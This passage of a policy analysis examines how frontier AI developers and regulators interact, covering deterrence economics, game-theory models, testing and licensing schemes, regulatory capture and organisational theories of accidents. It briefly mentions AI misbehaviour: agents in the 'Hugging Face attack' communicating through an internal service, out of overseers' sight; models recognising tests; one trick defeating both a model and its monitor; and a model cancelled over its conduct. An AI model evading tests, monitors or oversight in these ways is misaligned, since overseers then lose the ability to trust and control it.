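The basic condition omits several factors that matter greatly to frontier developers. Reputation usually strengthens deterrence, since customers may leave a company that regulators have punished. But a disaster caused by one developer could turn the public against all of them, leaving the company responsible with only part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists such an "AI Three Mile Island" among the industry's possible distortions, along with competition, managers' interest in short-term profits and companies that cannot pay for the damage they cause.

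The threat of lawsuits is weaker for the worst risks because a developer may be unable to pay for all the damage. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The average harm is $1 billion, so a $200 million safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth buying. But a developer with $100 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so its own average loss is only $100 million, and it would not buy the safeguard if it considered only its own money.

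Competition raises the gain, g. If launching before a rival were worth $2 billion, the largest fine the EU could impose on this company would not deter it, even if it were certain to be caught. The power to take a model off the market would be a stronger threat, because it could remove the gain.

Developers also sometimes hold back when they face no obvious penalty. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without any known legal order, and its reasons may have included conscience, reputation or fear of later lawsuits. The formula can show that a penalty is too small to matter to a company that cares only about profit, but it is a poor way to predict what a particular developer will do.

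### A game with users, developers and regulators

The deterrence condition also assumes that the regulator will make the effort to enforce the rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) treats enforcement as a choice. In its model, users either trust and adopt an AI system or don't use it. Developers either build safely, at extra cost, or build unsafely. Regulators either pay to enforce the rules or do nothing. Members of each group tend to copy whoever is doing better, so they don't need to work out the best strategy.

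The payoffs below use the paper's example values. Adoption is worth 4 to each party if the system is safe. Safe development lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the regulator's payoff by another 0.5 and the developer's by 1.5. An unsafe system is worth 0.8 to the user in this example, but its value could also be negative.

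| Developer | Regulator | User gets | Developer gets | Regulator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does nothing | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does nothing | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |

*Payoffs when users trust the system, calculated from the model of Alalawi and colleagues.*

Enforcement would give developers a reason to be safe, since they earn 3.5 by being safe and 2.5 by being unsafe when a regulator enforces the rules. But the regulator always earns more by doing nothing, so idle regulators become more common, and then unsafe developers do too. Harsher punishment does not help, because idle regulators do not impose it. Users end up with unsafe AI if it is still of some use to them, and otherwise with no AI.

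In the model, developers do better by being safe when the punishment, multiplied by the share of users who trust and the share of regulators who enforce, exceeds the cost of safety. With these numbers, the product of the two shares must exceed one third. This is the same condition as pF > g, but p now depends on what users and regulators do.

Alalawi and colleagues found two changes that allow safe development to evolve. In one, the government rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. A reward of 2 would raise the regulator's payoff for catching one from 3 to 5, which is more than it gets for doing nothing. But as more developers become safe, there are fewer to catch. With these numbers, enforcing has a higher payoff than doing nothing only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. Below that share, regulators enforce less, unsafe development returns and the cycle repeats.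 The reward also fails if unsafe AI is so harmful that users stay away altogether.

The other change is to let users see which regulators do their job, so that they can refuse AI overseen by the rest. Because the model ties a regulator's funding to adoption, an idle regulator then earns nothing, while an active one earns 3.5 when developers are safe (4 from adoption minus 0.5 for enforcement). This can sustain safe development if enforcement costs little. When the researchers raised the cost of enforcement to 5, more than a regulator earns from adoption, the change was no longer enough.

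The result about cost is probably the most useful for frontier AI. Alalawi and colleagues pointed out that evaluators of advanced models need expensive hardware and compete with developers for the same experts. The rest of the model fits less well. AISI and CAISI do not earn more when more people use AI, although New York's new office, which developers pay for, comes a little closer to that arrangement. Someone whose hospital is hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have chosen to use AI. The model also leaves out races between developers and the possibility that companies move to places with weaker rules.

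Users would also need a way to learn which regulators are good. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) adds journalists and other commentators, who can either investigate or guess. In its model, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance that a guess is wrong multiplied by what a mistake would cost the commentator. If guesses are wrong 30% of the time and a mistake costs $100,000, it is worth spending up to $30,000 to investigate. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of even the most limited frontier audit at $300,000 or more, so someone other than the commentator will usually have to pay for thorough outside scrutiny.

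### The same game played by language models

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), a team that included some of the same researchers, repeated the three-player game with AI agents. They assigned three copies of the same language model the roles of user, developer and regulator, and described the payoffs to them. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Mistral Large in games of one round and of ten.

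The agents were generally less trusting and less compliant than the theory predicted. In one-round games, letting users base their trust on the regulator's reputation had opposite effects on the two models. The GPT-4o agents became more trusting and compliant, while with Mistral Large, users mostly refused to trust, developers built unsafely and regulators did nothing. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's agents dipped and then recovered.

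If replacing one language model with another reverses a result, the experiment is weak evidence about how companies and officials would behave. Buscemi and colleagues warned that the choice of model profoundly affects the results. The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the original theory, but it is a good reason not to let AI agents like these help run regulation.

### Where should a safety rule apply?

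*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this setting, a weak safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all. This could happen if the original developer spends less on safety because it knows the specialist must meet the minimum anyway.

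This result is theoretical, but it is relevant to Britain's policy of regulating AI mainly at the point of use. A hospital supplier could add safeguards to a frontier model for medical work while the developer does less to make the underlying model safe for everyone else. The result counts against weak, misplaced rules, but it doesn't rule out regulating specialists like this supplier.

### Rules that make unsafe developers stay away

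A well-designed rule might lead unsafe developers to stay out of the market without anyone having to catch them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is possible if the regulator can see only a model's behaviour in tests. In the paper's scheme, a developer pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on the test results.

Suppose a full licence is worth $5 billion and an unsafe model has a 2% chance of passing the test by luck. A developer with an unsafe model would earn $100 million on average by taking the test, so a $100 million fee would leave it with nothing to gain. A developer with a safe model would pass far more often and would still want to pay. The fee puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows more about its model than the regulator does.

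Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme can separate safe developers from unsafe ones only if borderline cases count as failing and so does every random mixture of failing behaviours. Otherwise, a developer could pass by combining failing models.

For example, a regulator might require a model to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests about hacking and more than 90% of those about biological weapons. Model A refuses 99% of the hacking requests but only 85% of the biological ones, and model B does the reverse, so both fail. A developer that sent each request to A or B with equal probability would refuse 92% of both kinds and pass. The regulator could accept this mixture and leave the loophole open, or reject every result that a mixture could produce. The second choice would also fail an honest developer whose single model refused 92% of both.

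A checklist of separate requirements often has this problem, even if each requirement works well by itself. One solution is to set a threshold for the average of the two scores, since mixing two models with failing averages can never produce one with a passing average. But a developer could then make up for weak protection against biological weapons with excellent protection against hacking, which few regulators would want.

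The theorem is mathematically sound, but the scheme assumes that developers act rationally and that one company's decision does not depend on its rivals. A developer in a race might enter at a loss to avoid falling behind. The tests must also reflect how the model behaves in use, which is doubtful if the model can recognise a test. The paper's experiments used invented data and a model that classified pictures of birds, both very different from frontier AI.

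### What counts as regulatory capture?

Regulators may be lazy, as the game models assume, but they may also come to favour the companies they regulate. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes regulatory capture as industry taking over regulation so that it puts private benefit ahead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a broader definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Dal Bó's definition would count almost any successful lobbying as capture, while the narrower one requires a critic to show that the public lost out. That is much harder, because a rule that companies like may also be a good rule.

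Regulatory capture can happen when staff move between regulators and developers. *Both eyes open* points out that people qualified to work in the industry often have the skills and contacts needed at the regulator. An official who hopes to join a developer has a reason not to offend it. In a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, von Knebel adds that regulators struggle to match private salaries. Borrowing staff from companies would add expertise but raise the same worry about divided loyalties.

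Regulators can also depend on a developer's goodwill for access. If the developer can refuse the next test, testers have a reason to soften their report on the current one, even if nobody asks them to.

Reliance on the industry's expertise is harder to notice. Officials who know little about a new technology ask the people who understand it best, many of whom work for the developers. Those experts may be sincere and still describe the problem in a way that suits their employer. Hadfield and Clark, in *Regulatory Markets*, count shared professional networks and dependence on companies' information among the subtler forms of capture. They hope that private regulators would reduce this dependence by giving the government several sources of information, but acknowledge that those regulators might help their clients cheat.

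Regulatory capture can lead to stricter rules as well as weaker ones. The R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, warns that established companies can benefit from strict rules that raise their rivals' costs. A licence that costs $20 million is a small expense for OpenAI but could put a start-up out of business. Dean Ball was less worried about this in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. He thought a central AI regulator would also face pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors and the media.

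### Is there evidence of capture in AI policy?

There is good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy, but much less that they have captured a particular body. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American policy about how industry exerts influence. Agenda-setting, which means shaping which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in 9. The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how often industry influence succeeded.

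The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a larger analysis of 100 news stories about the negotiations over the AI Act and three AI summits, in which researchers found 249 cases that fitted patterns of capture. One common pattern was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. But people can make that argument honestly, and a news report of it does not establish that it changed a decision.

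The reason for the cuts to California's bill is similarly unclear. The cuts suited developers, and Anthropic supported the bill, but the Assembly's analysis does not attribute the lower penalty to lobbying. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, so legislators had their own reason to be cautious.

Britain's reluctance to legislate is harder to classify. Ministers feared losing access to American models, although no developer is known to have threatened to withdraw them. Industry's interests clearly influenced policy, so the reluctance would count as capture under Dal Bó's definition. Under the narrower definition, whether it counts depends on whether British people are better off with early access to the models or with a law.

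The most direct evidence that dependence on access affects a report comes from METR, a private evaluator. Its worry about future invitations influenced some of its drafting after the Hugging Face attack. The known pressure on CAISI came from the White House. Such political interference also threatens a tester's independence, but it is not capture by industry.

### Are testing institutes less exposed?

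*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) argued that institutes like AISI may be better placed than regulators to work closely with developers. They do technical work and leave enforcement to other agencies, and a company has less to gain from influencing a body that cannot fine it or block its product. As public bodies, the institutes should also be more attentive to the public interest than testers run by the industry. Staying small and free of regulatory powers has helped them avoid bureaucracy and political fights, and their focus on frontier technical work may have helped some of them attract leading researchers.

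A testing body that cannot require a developer to hand over a model may have more reason to please that developer. Araujo and colleagues acknowledged this concern and added that a friendly voluntary arrangement might make governments less willing to regulate effectively. A developer can also use a good test result to reassure customers and politicians, so it may want to influence even a tester with no enforcement powers. And if the technical experts work in one agency and the enforcement staff in another, the regulator may have to rely on the industry for technical advice.

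AISI kept its access to OpenAI's models after its unfavourable finding about GPT-6 Astra, which gives the optimistic view some support, but that finding came too late to threaten a launch. A harder test would be if an evaluator published a damaging report a week before a major release and then asked to see the next model.

The two sides disagree less about giving an institute a legal right of access. The institute could then criticise a developer without fearing that it would lose access, and since it still could not issue licences or fines, the company would have none to lobby over. But the institute might lose some of the informal cooperation that comes with goodwill.

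## What does organisational theory explain about developers and regulators?

A developer employs researchers, security staff, lawyers and product managers, who know and want different things, and a regulator is similarly divided. Economic models usually treat a developer as one decision-maker that weighs costs against gains. Theories of organisations help explain how a company can complete every safety procedure and still miss a danger. But researchers have tested only one of the main theories, decoupling, on data from AI companies, and they have mostly studied the companies' ethics work rather than frontier model releases.

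### Decoupling

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its daily work. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations set up departments, policies and procedures partly because society expects them to. This helps them win trust and raise money, even if the work does not improve. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and different outsiders may demand incompatible things. An organisation can avoid these conflicts by keeping the official structure and letting staff work much as before. People inside and outside the organisation then tend not to inspect the work closely.

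Meyer and Rowan relied on earlier research and on examples, many of them from schools and hospitals. They wrote that hospitals tried to ignore their cure rates and that schools played down measures of achievement. Car makers were less able to do this because customers can inspect a car. Customers can likewise tell quickly whether a frontier model writes good code, but they can hardly judge whether it would help someone build a weapon. If the theory is right, decoupling should be more common in a developer's safety work than in its product work.

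Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for decoupling inside technology companies. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI. Colleagues generally welcomed these workers' aims, but the companies prioritised launching products, so concerns that might delay a launch could easily go unaddressed. Managers rewarded results they could measure, which ethics work seldom produced. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers depended on. Workers who raised problems also took a personal risk.

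A policy can fail because staff ignore it, or because it doesn't achieve its purpose even when they follow it faithfully. Ali and colleagues, drawing on the organisation scholars Bromley and Powell, considered the second problem likely in AI ethics because the results are so hard to measure. A frontier developer could have this problem if it ran every test in its safety framework on a model that recognised the tests.

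The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in companies. Early studies often found a gap between a company's principles and what its technical teams did, and individual enthusiasts did much of the responsible AI work. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, compulsory checklists and internal audits. Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners feared their work was becoming a box-ticking exercise.

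Deng and colleagues warned of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the procedures a regulator expects without reducing the risk. They cited the legal scholar Lauren Edelman's research on American anti-discrimination law, which found that employers responded to vague duties by adding personnel procedures, and that courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct even where little had changed. A court could make the same mistake with a long and detailed safety framework. However, the review found that companies often hired staff and funded safety work because they expected regulation, sometimes before any authority could enforce it.

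These studies provide limited evidence about frontier developers. Interviews were the main method, and only two studies included controlled experiments, so the findings depend heavily on what people said about their own workplaces. Most of the studies also concerned older kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues, five of whom work at Microsoft Research, called for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

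Meyer and Rowan expected organisations in the same industry to have similar structures but different practices. The leading developers' frameworks do follow similar steps, and developers have a strong motive to let practice diverge from them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites Schuett's argument that pausing is so expensive that developers are tempted to comply superficially. OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against a complete decoupling of practice from frameworks, because problems with the model's conduct did stop a launch. Decoupling can also happen at regulators, where an agency that receives every report on time looks effective from outside even if nobody there has time to read them.

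### Can more oversight mean less control?

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further than Meyer and Rowan. A decoupled committee makes little difference to the work, but Frimpong argues that adding committees and procedures can actively weaken an organisation's control of its AI. There are four ways this could happen:

- Authority fragments. In a bank that uses AI to approve loans, the technical, compliance, legal, data and operations teams may each be responsible for part of the system, with nobody clearly entitled to switch it off.
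- Oversight becomes symbolic, as when an ethics committee can advise but not veto.
- Control moves outside. The bank answers for the loans, but its supplier owns the model and can change it.
- Decisions slow down because staff wait for reviews or fear liability.

Frimpong built the hypothesis from earlier theory and collected no new data to test it. The hypothesis fits banks and hospitals that buy AI better than it fits frontier developers, which own their models. Fragmented authority and slow decisions could still affect a developer. Under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee will oversee safety. If each assumed that another had to approve an emergency pause, the company could react more slowly than before. Federal oversight in the United States, which involves several agencies, could have the same problem.

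An extra rule can also strengthen control. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert, which makes clear when staff must pause an activity. Frimpong recommends that regulators check whether someone in the organisation has the authority and technical access to intervene. At a frontier developer, an inspector could ask who can stop a training run overnight, then hold a drill.

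### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how an organisation can drift into danger while its members believe they are being careful. People depart from a safety norm and nothing bad happens. After enough repetitions, they come to regard the departure as normal.

Her evidence came from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. By then NASA expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe. Vaughan thought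 the managers sincerely believed the shuttle would be fine and had not knowingly gambled with lives.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, compared AI developers with the organisations behind three disasters: *Challenger*, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They found four mechanisms in the earlier cases and looked for each in AI.

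| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Boeing modified the old 737 because designing a new aircraft would have taken longer and cost more | In a race with rivals, a test that might delay a launch looks like an obstacle |
| False assurance from past success | NASA took each safe flight as evidence that damaged seals were acceptable | Developers take an uneventful launch as evidence that their tests work |
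| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island worked round small faults without reporting them systematically | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who approve releases |
| Weakening of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety work that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) nominally oversaw | Developers define and run the evaluations that decide their own releases |

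*The four mechanisms, from Barkett and colleagues.*

In a large organisation, information can fail to reach the right person simply because different departments do different jobs. This is called structural secrecy, and it can happen without anyone hiding anything. Similarly, officials can lose their independence without bribery or lobbying. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, the FAA had come to trust Boeing instead of checking its work, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers' objections.

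If the theory applies to AI, every launch without incident will make it harder for a regulator to ask for more evidence about the next model. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Boeing argued to regulators that the flight-control software later involved in the 737 MAX crashes had already worked well in a military tanker. But the software worked differently in important ways in the 737 MAX, and Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences. The EU's Code of Practice creates a similar risk because it lets a developer skip outside testing if its new model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating work only if somebody checks that the two models are alike.

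The Hugging Face attack partly fits the theory. In June 2026, OpenAI staff found agents communicating through an internal service and let the test continue, much as NASA had accepted the damaged seals. But OpenAI's lapse lasted weeks rather than the years that NASA's drift took, and the company tightened its rules afterwards. The staff could equally have made an ordinary mistake because they did not understand what they were seeing.

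Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they argue by analogy. They chose disasters that investigators had thoroughly documented, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. They also concede that AI developers discuss their own risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

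Outsiders could use the published histories of safety frameworks to test whether developers are learning or normalising deviance. If developers are learning, they would revise their rules mainly in response to new safety information. If they are normalising deviance, they would loosen the rules after competitive events, such as a rival's launch. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause looks more like normalisation, since the company gave competition as a reason. Its delay of pretraining in November looks more like learning. Two decisions by one company are too few to answer the question, but a researcher could classify every revision by every developer according to what prompted it.

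Barkett and colleagues recommend separating the authority to halt a release from the authority to ship it, and requiring fresh evidence of safety at each stage. They also want investigators like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, who are independent of both the aviation industry and its regulator and publish their findings in full. METR's investigation at OpenAI was less independent because OpenAI set the scope.

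### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable, even with better management, in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody expected. In a tightly coupled system, there is so little slack between the parts that a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow developed the theory after studying Three Mile Island, where a valve stuck open and contradictory instrument readings kept the operators from understanding what was happening inside the reactor.

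Kroll and colleagues apply this thinking to AI systems in use. An accident can happen even when every component works as designed, so a model's good benchmark score does not establish that the whole system is safe. They also object to multiplying small probabilities of failure, because safeguards can fail together, as when one trick defeats both a model and its monitor. They reject speculation about the dangers of future AI as a distraction.

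Partly in reaction to Perrow, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others studied organisations that operate dangerous technology with few accidents, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises five habits of these "high-reliability organisations":

- They study near misses, and treat a lack of failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
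- They bring in people with varied expertise to challenge simple explanations.
- A small group always knows in detail what the system is doing.
- Teams practise dealing with surprises.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

Dietterich, a computer scientist, argued that nobody should use AI for a high-risk task unless the organisation around it can work this way. South Wales Police tried face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms. Careful staff could check each match at an event, but an officer facing an armed suspect could not check alerts from a body camera.

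These theories can explain the same incident in different ways, and the known facts of the Hugging Face attack support both explanations. A high-reliability researcher might say that the attack happened because leaders at OpenAI did not understand the message board and staff did not halt the test. Perrow's followers might point out that an ordinary internal service had let supposedly separate agents work together.

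The two theories differ more in their practical advice. A regulator who accepted high reliability theory would inspect how a developer handles near misses and whether junior staff can stop a test. One who agreed with Perrow would want fewer connections and more slack, and might require developers to test dangerous models on computers with no physical link to the internet. Where that was impossible, the regulator might forbid the activity. Perrow's approach seems safer for the most dangerous tests, because frontier developers have had little time to form reliable habits. They may replace their best model within months, while a nuclear plant can run the same reactor for decades.

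### Loose coupling

Loose coupling describes the conflict between autonomy and cohesion more directly than any of the other theories. Two organisations, or two parts of one, are loosely coupled if they respond to each other but keep their separate identities. The psychologist Karl Weick published the idea in 1976, after a workshop on research into education. Weick recalled in *Loose Coupling* (1988) that the participants thought theorists were portraying organisations as more unified than they were. Schools were the main example. A head teacher can set a policy for the whole school but seldom sees how each teacher applies it in the classroom.

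Orton and Weick later defined loose coupling by two qualities, distinctiveness and responsiveness (quoted on the management website Leading Sapiens, 2024). No published study appears to apply loose coupling to AI developers and regulators, so the examples below are only illustrations.

| Relationship | Distinct? | Responsive? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | No | Yes | The developer's staff do the regulator's checks, and the regulator adopts their conclusions |
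| Decoupled | Yes | No | The regulator publishes a finding, and the developer carries on as before |
| Loosely coupled | Yes | Yes | The developer chooses its own tests but must answer the regulator's findings by a deadline |

*The three relationships in Orton and Weick's definition, with invented examples.*

Distinctiveness is close to developer autonomy. Responsiveness is part of regulatory cohesion, which also requires different authorities to make compatible rules. Because distinctiveness and responsiveness are separate qualities, a developer does not have to lose autonomy every time a regulator gains influence. Weick added that organisations can be tightly connected in some respects and loosely in others. A law could therefore fix the deadline and format for incident reports while leaving test methods to the developer. Schuett and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement for other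 reasons.

By this measure, Britain's system keeps the two sides distinct but cannot guarantee that the developer will respond, as OpenAI's apparent inaction after AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra suggests. The EU can force the developer to respond, though possibly only after a model is on sale.

The closest recent application is to the construction industry, where companies form temporary teams and have little to do with each other afterwards. Tamanna and Uddin (2026), in *What Is Under the Hood?*, studied 904 software projects for this industry and found that tools written separately often relied on the same code. Of the 395 projects with known vulnerabilities, about 70% were exposed through two families of software packages. The companies were loosely coupled, but a flaw in the shared code could affect many of them at once, and nobody was well placed to organise the repairs.

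AI may have the same mismatch between how fast a flaw can spread and how fast organisations can respond together. Thousands of businesses can build products on one frontier model, so a single flaw could reach all of them in a day. The developer, its customers and several national authorities would then have to coordinate a response. Loose coupling between these organisations lets each adapt to local conditions and can contain a local failure, but it makes a rapid joint response harder.

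Weick admitted that the concept had produced more discussion than research and still needed a central hypothesis. The concept is useful for describing a relationship between a developer and a regulator, but it does not determine how responsive a developer should be or which decisions a regulator should leave alone.

### Multiteam systems

Organisational psychologists use the term "multiteam system" for separate teams that pursue their own aims as well as a shared goal. Examples come from industry, the military and sport. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports that studies of people conflict on what makes such systems work, including how closely the teams should be connected. The paper applies the idea to teams of software agents and varies how much the agents share one another's interests. No published work seems to apply the idea to AI developers and regulators.

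Suppose that pausing a model would cost its developer $10 million and bring everyone together a benefit of $30 million. A developer that gave 80% weight to its own result and 20% to the shared result would not pause, since 0.8 × −10 + 0.2 × 30 = −2. It would pause if it gave the shared result more than 25% of the weight. A regulator could change the decision by making the pause cheaper or by getting the developer to give more weight to the shared result.

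During the Hugging Face attack, the teams involved shared only some goals. OpenAI and Hugging Face both wanted to find the source of the attack, but OpenAI also risked being sued, and California later wanted evidence for a lawsuit. The shared "if-then" plans that Mengesha proposes might help such teams in a technical emergency, but they would not remove the conflict between a company and a state that may sue it.

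### Which theories have evidence from AI companies?

Decoupling has the most direct support, from interviews and surveys in technology companies. The case for applying the other theories to frontier developers rests on analogy, earlier theory or single incidents. They may still be correct, and the research on *Challenger* and the 737 MAX is far more detailed than anything available about a frontier developer. But each of these theories still needs a test that could show it to be wrong.

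| Theory | Evidence from AI companies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Interviews and surveys, mostly outside frontier developers | Safety staff regularly change or stop launches, and outside checks find that the safeguards work |
| Governance inversion | None; an untested hypothesis | Companies stop dangerous systems at least as quickly after new rules as before |
| Normalisation of deviance | Public documents and incidents, argued by analogy | Developers tighten rules after near misses and do not loosen them when rivals advance |
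| High reliability | None; argued by analogy | Developers with the five habits have as many serious incidents as similar developers without them |
| Normal accidents | None; argued by analogy | Complex, tightly coupled AI systems run for decades without a serious accident |
| Loose coupling | None | Developers that must answer regulators' findings, but choose their own methods, are no safer than those under either of the other two arrangements |
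| Multiteam systems | None | Developers and agencies that train together handle emergencies no better than those that do not |

*How well each theory is supported as an account of AI developers and regulators.*

Perrow's theory is the hardest to refute, because a decade without an accident could always be luck. Governance inversion should be among the easiest to refute, because a researcher could measure the time between an alert and a pause at several companies before and after a new law, if the companies kept and shared the records.

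Those records are hard to get. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements. Regulators could learn more by requiring each developer to record every time a safety employee asks to delay, change or stop a release, and what managers decided and why.
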